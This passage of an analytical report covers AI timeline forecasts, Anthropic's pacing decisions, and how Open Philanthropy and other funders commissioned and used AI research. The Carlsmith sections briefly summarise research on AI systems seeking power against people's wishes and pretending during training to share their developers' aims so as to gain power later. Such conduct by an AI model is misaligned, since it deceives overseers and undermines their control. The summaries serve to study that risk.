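Anthropic's executives also have to decide how fast to develop new models. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Smaller-scale research would continue, and the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

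The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published an estimate of the effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reported that in the group's model, the six-week delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect still appears small, presumably because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods while they wait.

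Another of Amodei's commitments seems to do more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make its successors more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effects of both waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimated how both would affect the arrival of superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

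| Waiting period before a new model is used for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The similarity between the two sets of results offers limited reassurance because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so any mistake in it would affect both. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also depend on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He describes the figures as the middle of a wide range.

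These estimates could change what Anthropic does in January. If the company mainly wants more time before dangerous AI arrives, extending the pretraining delay is a poor way to get it, and a longer waiting period looks much better. The estimates could also affect the law that Amodei wants. He has written that pacing might greatly reduce the risk if it added "even an extra year or two", but a 60-day wait adds about four months in the model. Lifland recommends a longer wait.

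The estimate of two to three days couldn't have influenced the original decision, because Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in a filing of 26 October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Anthropic also can't use the estimate to determine whether the delay was worthwhile. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and the company has moved dozens of engineers to that kind of work. If they make the next model much harder to steal, the six-week delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it. Judging that would require comparing Anthropic's security in November with its security in January, and outsiders can't see enough to do so.

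Lifland presents his post as a reaction to Amodei's and mentions no client. His group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and welcomed it, though readers might suspect a group with that position of playing down a modest step. Other people could run the model, which makes its results easier to challenge. An executive who wanted such an estimate before deciding would have had to ask for one in October.

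### Potential users who seem not to ask

Many wealthy donors could use research on AI before they choose a cause. Berger thinks advising new philanthropists on this choice could eventually account for much of the value of Coefficient Giving's partnerships. In early 2025, however, it was a small part of the work, because nearly all the donors already had fairly well-defined interests. A donor who plans to fund a ten-year vaccine programme might still want to know whether AI will make the work much faster in year five. The answer could change which parts to pay for first, even if the donor never funds AI safety.

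The Humanity AI coalition has a similar problem. Its members, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced in October 2025 that they would spend $500 million over five years. They described their plans by subject, including democracy, education and work, rather than by what they expected AI to be able to do. But a five-year programme to retrain office workers depends on which office jobs will exist when it ends. The coalition could ask forecasters about a few occupations before it makes the grants, and again each year.

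Investors have even more money at stake. Anthropic's October filing listed the delay among the risks to its business, but Tech Trenches reports that its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. If Lifland is right that the delay sets progress back only a few days, investors had little reason to worry. An investor who had paid for that estimate in advance would have had good reason to keep it private.

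## Reports written inside the funder, and whether they steered its money

Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff published long reports on when transformative AI would arrive, how likely it was to end in catastrophe and how quickly it would take over human work. The organisation called them worldview investigations because each dealt with a large, uncertain question that affected what to fund. The reports are central to the dispute over Yudkowsky's charge that bad forecasts had controlled the funder's grants.

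### Why a foundation wrote its own reports

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best known of the reports, thinks they existed largely because Karnofsky wanted them. In an interview released in February 2026 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, she said he was driven to work out timelines, takeoff speeds and exactly how AI might take over the world, and that he liked to have answers to the ten best counterarguments and then to the replies. She thinks that under another leader, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid a group such as the Future of Humanity Institute to do this thinking.

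Cotra joined in 2016 and made no grants until 2022, which she found a little strange at an organisation that existed to give money away. She would work on a question for months, until she could have a long, reasonable conversation with people who thought her too pessimistic and with people who thought her not pessimistic enough. Most grants never got this much thought. Such work takes a lot of time, and a funder that has done it may still be uncertain and want to spread its money across different options, as it would have done without the research.

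For each investigation, a lead author took a question, built a model or an argument, collected comments from outside experts and then published the reasoning along with the result. Shah recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that this generally took more than a year, and that expert review was a slow last stage. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds fits that description. A commenter who did much of the engineering for it wrote that Davidson had the basic model working in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, dealing with feedback and checking that the results were robust.

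The reports also built on one another. For her forecast, Cotra needed an estimate of how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and Joe Carlsmith's 2020 study estimated this using four different methods.

### The forecast that came first

The AI programme was already several years old when these reports appeared. Karnofsky published its founding forecast in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* summarises that piece as defining transformative AI and arguing that there is a more than 10% chance that somebody will develop it by 2036. The forecast raised the priority Karnofsky gave to AI, though he wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area without it.

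He disclosed that the technical advisers he had talked to most were close friends: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later helped to found Anthropic, and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He warned that all three were early in their careers, that they didn't represent researchers in general, and that relying on them too heavily was risky.

His friends' influence seems to have served him well. The statement suggested that a few broadly applicable methods might bring rapid progress on a very wide range of intellectual tasks, and cited deep learning as an area of recent, impressive progress. Deep learning has since produced systems that write, program and do mathematics.

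### Cotra's comparison with biology

In her 2020 report, *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*, Cotra forecast when somebody would be able to afford to train a transformative model. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra based her forecast on estimates of how many operations a transformative model would need, how fast better algorithms would reduce that number, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend.

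Nobody knew the required number, so she averaged six guesses from biology, giving more weight to those she found more plausible. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* quoted her assumptions.

| Comparison | Operations needed with 2020 algorithms (median) | Time for better algorithms to halve the number |
|---|---|---|
| What one human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
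| A brain-like network learning tasks that last seconds | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| A network about as complex as the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| A brain-like network learning tasks of medium length | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| A brain-like network learning tasks that last years | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| Everything that animal brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

The median date that came out was about 2050.

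A simplified calculation shows how much the date depends on rates of growth. The fourth comparison, which is near the middle, needs about 300 billion times as many operations as GPT-3 did. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a follow-up review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective computation (the number of operations, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, developers would close the gap in about 21 years, or around 2041. Her full model gave a later date partly because it put some weight on the harder comparisons and limited how far algorithms could improve.

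Effective computation actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, which would close the same gap in 11 years, or around 2031. In 2025 John Crox did a more careful calculation, using Epoch AI's measurements in Davidson's later version of the model, and got 2030.

Most of the error came from the column of halving times. They imply that algorithms would become 22% to 41% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, in which the operations needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year, already too low for the most advanced AI. She then assumed even slower progress, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a simple image test but not at transformative AI.

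She had warned readers in the report that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things, and the criticism has held up well. The review found that using only the most plausible comparison would barely have moved the date. A few more weeks of research on algorithms could therefore have improved the forecast more than all the work on evolution and the genome did.

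Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a related fault. Cotra gave single values to some of the most important inputs when she should have given ranges, which made the model's forecast overconfident. It put the chance of a date as early as 2030 below 10%.

The forecast hasn't failed yet, since 2050 is still far off. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year. Matthew Barnett pointed out in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that this is an extreme standard, since the economy would more than double in four years. His own median date for AI that meets it was about 2045. Many people who say Cotra's date was far too late have much weaker AI in mind.

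Cotra's own statements since the 2020 report have all been much more urgent. By 2022 her median was 2040. In the 80,000 Hours interview she expected AI to beat the best human experts at every computer-based task, probably in the early 2030s. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These statements don't form a single series, because they concern different milestones and the last describes what the evidence would mean at face value.

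Other people could also change her numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, went through her spreadsheet at the time, replaced the values he disagreed with and remembers getting a median of about 2030. He considers his later work a continuation of hers. Yudkowsky thinks this counts against the method, because a model that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in may only be reflecting its user's intuition. Kokotajlo agrees that people fit models to their intuitions, but says that in this case playing with the model changed his. His experience supports publishing a spreadsheet along with a conclusion. If a funder had asked three well-informed people to fill it in separately in 2020, it would have seen how wide the disagreement was.

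### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in 2021, Joe Carlsmith estimated how likely AI systems were to seek power against people's wishes and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith split the route to catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

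| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands its own situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
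| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

So the answer was about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky calls this a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". He objects that a writer can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. At step five, for example, the reader must imagine a world in which powerful AI exists, is very hard to make safe and has already done a trillion dollars of damage. It is easy to forget these conditions and answer as if the world were still normal, which gives a figure that is too low.

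Small errors of this kind compound quickly when they are all in the same direction. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points would make the product 12%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8%. The result is therefore better read as a range of about 2% to 12%, assuming the steps are the right ones. Carlsmith also left out some dangers, and he paid less attention than others had to sudden leaps in ability and to one group using AI to dominate the world.

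But the steps do let people see exactly where they disagree. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later sorted evidence under claims that closely follow Carlsmith's premises. If recent progress has made someone certain of the first two steps, and they keep Carlsmith's other figures, their estimate is 9.9%. Anyone whose estimate is far higher must disagree with Carlsmith about at least one of steps three to five, and faster progress alone doesn't settle those.

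The 5% figure remains untested and may be untestable, because nobody would be in a position to check it after a catastrophe. Carlsmith then wrote a 2023 report on whether AI systems would pretend during training to have the aims their developers wanted, in order to gain power later. He called this outcome "disturbingly plausible", according to Open Philanthropy.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also says that it doesn't consider which interventions could lower the risk, or how they compare with work on other problems. So a funder that accepted its 5% estimate still had to decide separately what to pay for.

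### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. He started from Cotra's idea that ability depends on effective computation, and added a feedback loop. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up the research that produces better chips and algorithms, and its success attracts more investment. Effective computation then grows faster, so AI takes over still more tasks.

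The length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective computation it takes to do every task than to do the first 20%, and on how fast effective computation is growing. Suppose doing every task takes 1,000 times as much. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the takeoff lasts 5.4 years. At 10.7-fold it lasts 2.9 years, and if help from AI raises the rate to 30-fold, it lasts two years. Davidson gave roughly even odds that the takeoff would last less than three years.

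*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that including the feedback loop also moved the median date for advanced AI from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's dates were too late, as Cotra's were, because he had inherited her slow estimate of algorithmic progress.

The feedback loop looks better supported since METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It adds that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The study covers only one company and doesn't estimate how long the whole takeoff will last. Testing Davidson's three-year figure would require establishing when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed way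 to measure that.

Davidson has since argued, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, that AI research is only one of the feedback loops that AI could close. Cotra recommended the paper in her interview. Models run on chips, which factories make using specialised machines. AI that could also run the factories and obtain the raw materials could make more of itself without human workers. Cotra thinks people seldom discuss this stage because it would come after AI has automated research.

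### Yudkowsky's charge

In a post of 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky claimed that Open Philanthropy and its allies at Oxford had believed that the median date for advanced AI was at least thirty years away and that the risk of ruin was below 10%. He gave Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as the prime examples. He thought that both beliefs were badly reasoned and had been "in control of funding", and that the funder had promoted them at the expense of saner views.

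He asked for evidence against this. It had to show that, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, either people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had directed substantial money, or the funder had put its reputation behind their views. Staff disagreement in meetings or on internet forums wasn't enough, since organisations often tolerate dissent and then ignore it.

Shah, who had worked at a Berkeley research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, conceded part of the description. If he had to assign beliefs to Open Philanthropy as a whole around 2020, he would also say a median of about thirty years and a risk of about 10%, although this would leave out a great deal. But he didn't think it had set out to promote these beliefs. The reports gave different dates. According to Shah, an earlier report by Davidson, which looked at how long other technologies had taken, gave a significantly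 later date than Cotra's, and the takeoff report gave a significantly earlier one.

Open Philanthropy goes further and says it has never had an "institutional view" on AI, because its staff and grantees often disagree. Yudkowsky was asking which of those people had decided where the money went, and this doesn't answer his question.

### What the documents show

The best reply on that point apparently comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He cited the 2016 statement in which Karnofsky gave the chance of transformative AI *within* twenty years as a reason to make AI a high priority. Shlegeris argued that the programme was aimed largely at the possibility that AI would come early, whatever the median forecast was. He thought a funder that acted only on the assumption that AI was over thirty years away and the risk was under 10% would have made very different grants.

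Shah points out that people plan for early arrival because they expect to have more influence then. For example, suppose a funder puts the chance of early arrival at 20%, and a grant does 10 points of good in that case and 1 point otherwise. Early arrival then contributes 2 points to the grant's expected value (0.2 × 10), and late arrival contributes 0.8 (0.8 × 1). The funder should therefore choose its projects mainly for early arrival, even though it thinks late arrival is four times as likely.

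The forecast still affects how large the budget should be. If the funder raised the chance of early arrival to 50%, the same grant would be worth 5.5 points instead of 2.8, which would justify a larger programme. Karnofsky's words support this, since he tied the priority of the whole cause to his forecast. So the 2016 statement refutes the claim that a thirty-year median controlled the grants, but it shows that a belief about timelines did affect them. A more accurate belief might have led to more spending, but nobody in the discussion estimated how much more.

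Yudkowsky had dismissed this kind of evidence in advance. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within the week while someone else is trying to fill the lifeboats. Shlegeris thought the comparison unfair, because this passenger was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink. Yudkowsky answered that a funder who thinks disaster is distant and unlikely tends to pay for papers that do more harm than good. That is a different accusation, about whether the grants were useful, and even perfect timelines from the funder would not settle it.

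There is less documentary evidence on risk than on timing, and Shlegeris admitted that he had presented none on risk. In August 2022, however, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, in a passage that a commenter quotes in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Cotra argued in a 2022 report that takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead using the most straightforward methods. Both statements came from senior staff before ChatGPT's release, so the funder's staff were clearly not promoting only reassuring views. But these are statements of belief, and neither shows that the funder moved money because of it.

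The dates of the grants also limit how much the reports could have influenced them. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, lists 37 grants that staff made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Twenty date from 2019 or earlier, before Cotra, Carlsmith or Davidson had published any of the reports. The post explains what the funder was looking for, such as research on which AI abilities could have effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. It says the relevant systems will arrive in the coming decades, but gives no median date and no probability of catastrophe.

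It does credit Cotra, in a footnote, with its wording of the definition of transformative AI, and the funder used that definition to decide which governance work to focus on. This is a small but documented case of conceptual use, although the explanation does not include her numbers.

Factors other than forecasts could also change the size of a grant. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, received a grant that could have been anywhere from $0.5 million to $1.5 million. A commenter who had read Open Philanthropy's published account of the grant said the funder chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger one would send.

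Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford holds up worst. In 2017, Ord had staff at the Future of Humanity Institute draw curves showing when they expected artificial general intelligence, without seeing one another's. He later looked up the curves and reported their eight medians in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, seventeen years after the exercise. The eight were only part of Oxford, and Bostrom, the institute's director, wasn't among them, but they drew the curves at the time, so hindsight can't have shaped the results.

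### What people remember

Yudkowsky's argument rests mainly on his recollection that Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the funder's view, and that views like these would decide his organisation's chances of getting money. He names no speaker and gives no date. If he remembers the conversation correctly, it is direct evidence of how somebody at the funder described its decisions, though a staff member may be wrong about a colleague's reasons.

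Other people remember it differently. Shlegeris recalls that most people working on grants motivated by AI risk thought a takeover was more likely than Carlsmith did, and says he found the paper silly at the time. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people around the funder generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did in her report. He remembers close advisers who expected it in ten to twenty years. Karnofsky also remembers planning for short timelines. Because he was in charge, he is the best placed of the three to know, but he also has the most to defend.

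An anonymous commenter's recollection suggests why outsiders may have got a different impression. The commenter recalled attending a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom the funder worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. If such secrecy was common, the published reports would have made the people around the funder look more relaxed than they were. Yudkowsky would then have been right about the public effect, even though he was wrong about what these people privately believed.

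Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours somewhat undermines both sides. She wasn't replying to Yudkowsky, and she had left the funder for METR by the time it came out. She said that most decisions on technical grants between 2015 and 2022 seemed to depend on simple rules, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She also said that nobody had built a detailed strategy connecting each line of research to a way of preventing a takeover, and that this had put her off joining the grantmaking team. If she is right, neither her median nor anyone's shorter one had much effect on which technical researchers got money.

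She also described her work under Karnofsky as loosely connected to everything else. He gave her time and argued with her about the substance, much as the head of a university laboratory might, but he didn't tell her that he needed an answer for a particular decision. She contrasted this with 2025, when she worked for Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, and knew that Oehlsen would act on what she found. Her account carries weight because authors have reason to exaggerate their influence, and she played hers down. But she was outside the grantmaking team for most of the period and may not have seen how Karnofsky used her reports when he set budgets.

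The clearest case of an in-house researcher's thinking directing money came after Karnofsky had stepped away. Cotra took over the technical safety programme in late 2023, when everyone who had worked on its grants had left. She wanted early warning if AI agents were becoming really effective, so she invited researchers to propose harder and more realistic tests of them. The call for proposals described in detail what a good test would look like, and the funder granted $25 million through it. A companion call for other evidence of AI's effects led to another $2–3 million in grants.

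She had sent the leadership a long memo arguing that the funder should choose more of its safety grants this way, and hoped they would debate it with her. They were sceptical and short of time, and told her she could go ahead if she wanted. She was pleased with the grants, but accepts that a critic could say she might have funded twice as much work, across ten areas, with far less effort.

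## How research is commissioned and who advises the funder

A funder can choose a topic and let researchers design the work, as Cotra did when she invited proposals for harder tests of AI agents. It can also support a whole organisation, pay for a single project, sign a contract or offer a prize. These arrangements differ in who chooses the question, who controls the result, and what happens to researchers whose answer the funder dislikes.

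| Arrangement | Who sets the question | Who owns the result and sees it first | If the answer is unwelcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General support | The researchers | Usually the researchers | The funder may not renew the grant | $100,000 over two years to AI Impacts |
| Project grant | The researchers, with the funder's agreement | Usually the researchers | They keep the money but may not get another grant | $188,558 to Epoch |
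| Contract | The client | Usually the client | The contract determines what they can publish | FrontierMath for OpenAI (price not public) |
| Request for proposals | The funder picks the topic and applicants propose questions | Usually the researchers | As with a project grant | $200,000 to $2 million a year for work on AI governance |
| Prize | The sponsor | The entrants, who often publish before the judging | They may get nothing for their work | $225,000 for six essays |

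### Grants and calls for proposals

General support gives researchers the most freedom. After a first grant in December 2016, Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts another $100,000 over two years. AI Impacts planned to spend it on strategic questions about the risks of advanced AI, and could choose which ones. The funder influences such a grantee mainly by deciding whether to renew the grant. That influence is strong when one funder supplies most of the money, as Coefficient Giving does for Epoch AI.

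A project grant ties the money to a particular piece of work. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $188,558 for "worldview investigations" related to AI, the same name it used for its own staff's reports. Two months later, according to Epoch AI's list of funders, Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $6.9 million in general support. A grantee in that position has much more reason to worry about getting the next grant than about losing the project money, which it already has.

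A request for proposals is useful when the funder knows what it wants to learn but not who could find it out. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covered six subjects, one of which included timelines, takeoff speeds and the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. New grantees could typically expect $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Applicants began with a form that took about an hour, and Coefficient Giving aimed to respond to most applicants within a week. Those who passed spent another two to six hours on a full proposal. If the proposal succeeded, they worked out the details and the budget with the staff member investigating the grant.

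Coefficient Giving suggested asking whether a research project's most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. This is close to the test for a decision-relevant question. The funder also held applications for general support to a higher standard, and expected an organisation's plans to resemble its past successes. A new group with an unusual idea would therefore usually have needed to start with a project that the funder had examined closely.

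The call closed on 25 January 2026 because Coefficient Giving wanted its staff to spend more time looking for important gaps. This moves some of the choice of research questions from applicants back to the funder. Applicants also bear the risk that a funder's plans will change. When Coefficient Giving wound down its Forecasting Fund, it was still considering proposals from a separate call and expected to fund fewer of them than it had announced.

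### OpenAI's commission to Epoch AI

Under a contract, the client may own everything the researchers produce. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 advanced mathematics problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems, including OpenAI's, and publish the scores. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, and it also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

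Before announcing the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI as a supporter. OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December, when it announced its o3 model and used a FrontierMath score of about 25% to show what the model could do. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

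In January 2025, critics complained that Epoch AI had misled the public and the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Many had assumed that no AI company would see the material, since the point of using new, unpublished problems was to stop models from learning the answers in training. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

An Epoch AI employee replied that the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. In a fuller statement, Epoch AI added that it had always been free to tell contributors that *an* AI company was sponsoring the work. It hadn't done so systematically, and some of the mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known even that much. So better contract terms alone wouldn't have prevented all of the secrecy. Epoch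 AI promised that in future it would tell both contributors and the public about industry funding and access to data, and would tell contributors before they started work.

OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI was preparing 50 problems as an independent check, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. With so few problems, Epoch AI could detect only a large advantage. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both these problems and the other 250, luck alone would often produce a gap of six or seven percentage points between its scores. Epoch AI would therefore need to see a gap of about 13 points to be fairly confident that the model had benefited from OpenAI's access.

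Epoch AI continued to work with OpenAI after the dispute and lists two more contracts with it in 2026, including an audit of the FrontierMath data. Epoch AI doesn't list the prices, but one outsider used its job advertisements to estimate that the original benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. It says it spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research.

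### Two prizes for changing a funder's mind

With a prize, researchers do the work first and the sponsor then decides whether to pay for it. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its beliefs about AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, thought those beliefs might be badly wrong. He thought the whole subject might be "a misguided sideshow", or the fund might need to focus on it even more. He wrote that the answer could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

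The largest prizes depended on three probabilities. Beckstead defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Starting estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If someone develops AGI by 2070, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
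| Someone will develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone will develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The starting estimates were Beckstead's own betting odds, and he didn't claim that his colleagues shared them. The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for the best new reference work or critique on each question, and smaller prizes for other useful entries. Beckstead expected some entrants to doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit it had been a mistake, so the fund planned to have a panel of superforecasters read some entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused someone one of the largest prizes, it could recommend an award of at least $200,000.

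Even with perfectly fair judges, these thresholds made sceptics more likely to win, because arguments for greater danger or earlier AGI had to move the judge further. A judge who starts at 15% and weighs evidence well should expect to finish at 15% on average. If the only possible results are 7% and 35%, the judge must therefore finish at 7% about 71% of the time. The 71% figure also applies to the thresholds for AGI by 2043.

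FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would probably never be paid. Some people had already put weeks of work into their entries.

Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised that Open Philanthropy would run a successor to the Future Fund's prizes and accept work published since those prizes were announced. The new contest had much less money, $225,000 for six essays, and dropped the fixed thresholds. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked entrants about either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that AGI developed by 2070 would lead to an existential catastrophe. Judges from its staff gave two-thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the concepts involved.

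Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that nobody could write for one person's beliefs. It published the range of their estimates, which ran from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. It also said that its staff's published work broadly represented the panel's views, so a determined entrant could still learn a good deal about what the judges believed.

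In September 2023 Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the winners from 135 entries.

| Prize | Winner | Subject of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its training to behave well |
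| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance, by default, of pretending to share its developers' aims |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparisons with other kinds of event give a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably no threat to humanity's existence |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Forecasts of AI risk should allow for uncertainty about each step towards a catastrophe |

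The essay on financial markets caused the most argument. It argued that people who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so interest rates should be high if investors expect AGI. Rates weren't high, so either investors were wrong or AGI wasn't close. In the comments on Schukraft's post, Matthew Barnett objected that news of AGI might make people more eager to invest, which would push rates down. Another commenter thought it was already obvious, without studying interest rates, that markets weren't expecting AGI. Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest, replied that people with a lot of money at stake might be mistaken, but their opinion was still some evidence.

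Yudkowsky blamed the results on how the funder worked. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he complained that all the money had predictably gone to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, and that events had since moved the other way. He suspected that the organisation wanted to look daring while rewarding only disagreement that made its own views seem bold. Someone replied that one could just as plausibly have predicted the opposite, since a timid funder might want critics more alarmed than itself so that it looked moderate.

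Schukraft had already accepted that the winners were more sceptical than the funder. He didn't find this surprising, because the contest was looking for the best challenges to the funder's views. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2043 at 60% can also challenge a judge who puts it at 10%. Marius Hobbhahn's entry, which won nothing, argued that Cotra's model should have given earlier dates, and that now looks right.

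But six winners alone can't show that the judges were biased. Fair judges would choose six sceptical winners less than 2% of the time if half of the strong entries were sceptical, but about 18% of the time if three-quarters were. The complaint is also weaker on timelines than on risk, because only one of the six essays was mainly about when AGI would arrive.

The contest seems to have changed few minds. Schukraft wrote that the winning essays hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He had also warned that the judges found some of the essays' arguments much more convincing than others, but he didn't say which. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written a rebuttal of the essay on markets, pointed out that this omission made it hard for anyone else to build on the results.

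Open Philanthropy also awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated the risks of human extinction. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. Berger and Oehlsen later described the award as the contest's top prize, but according to Schukraft it was separate. The institute, too, already had ties to Open Philanthropy, which hadn't paid for the tournament but had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research nine months before the award.

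### The review of MIRI in 2016

Before Beckstead ran a prize, he led a much more intensive effort to judge the quality of research. In 2016 he was a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI mainly did mathematical work on how an ideal reasoning system should behave. Few people outside MIRI were qualified to assess this work, so Open Philanthropy set up a special review and published an account of the process.

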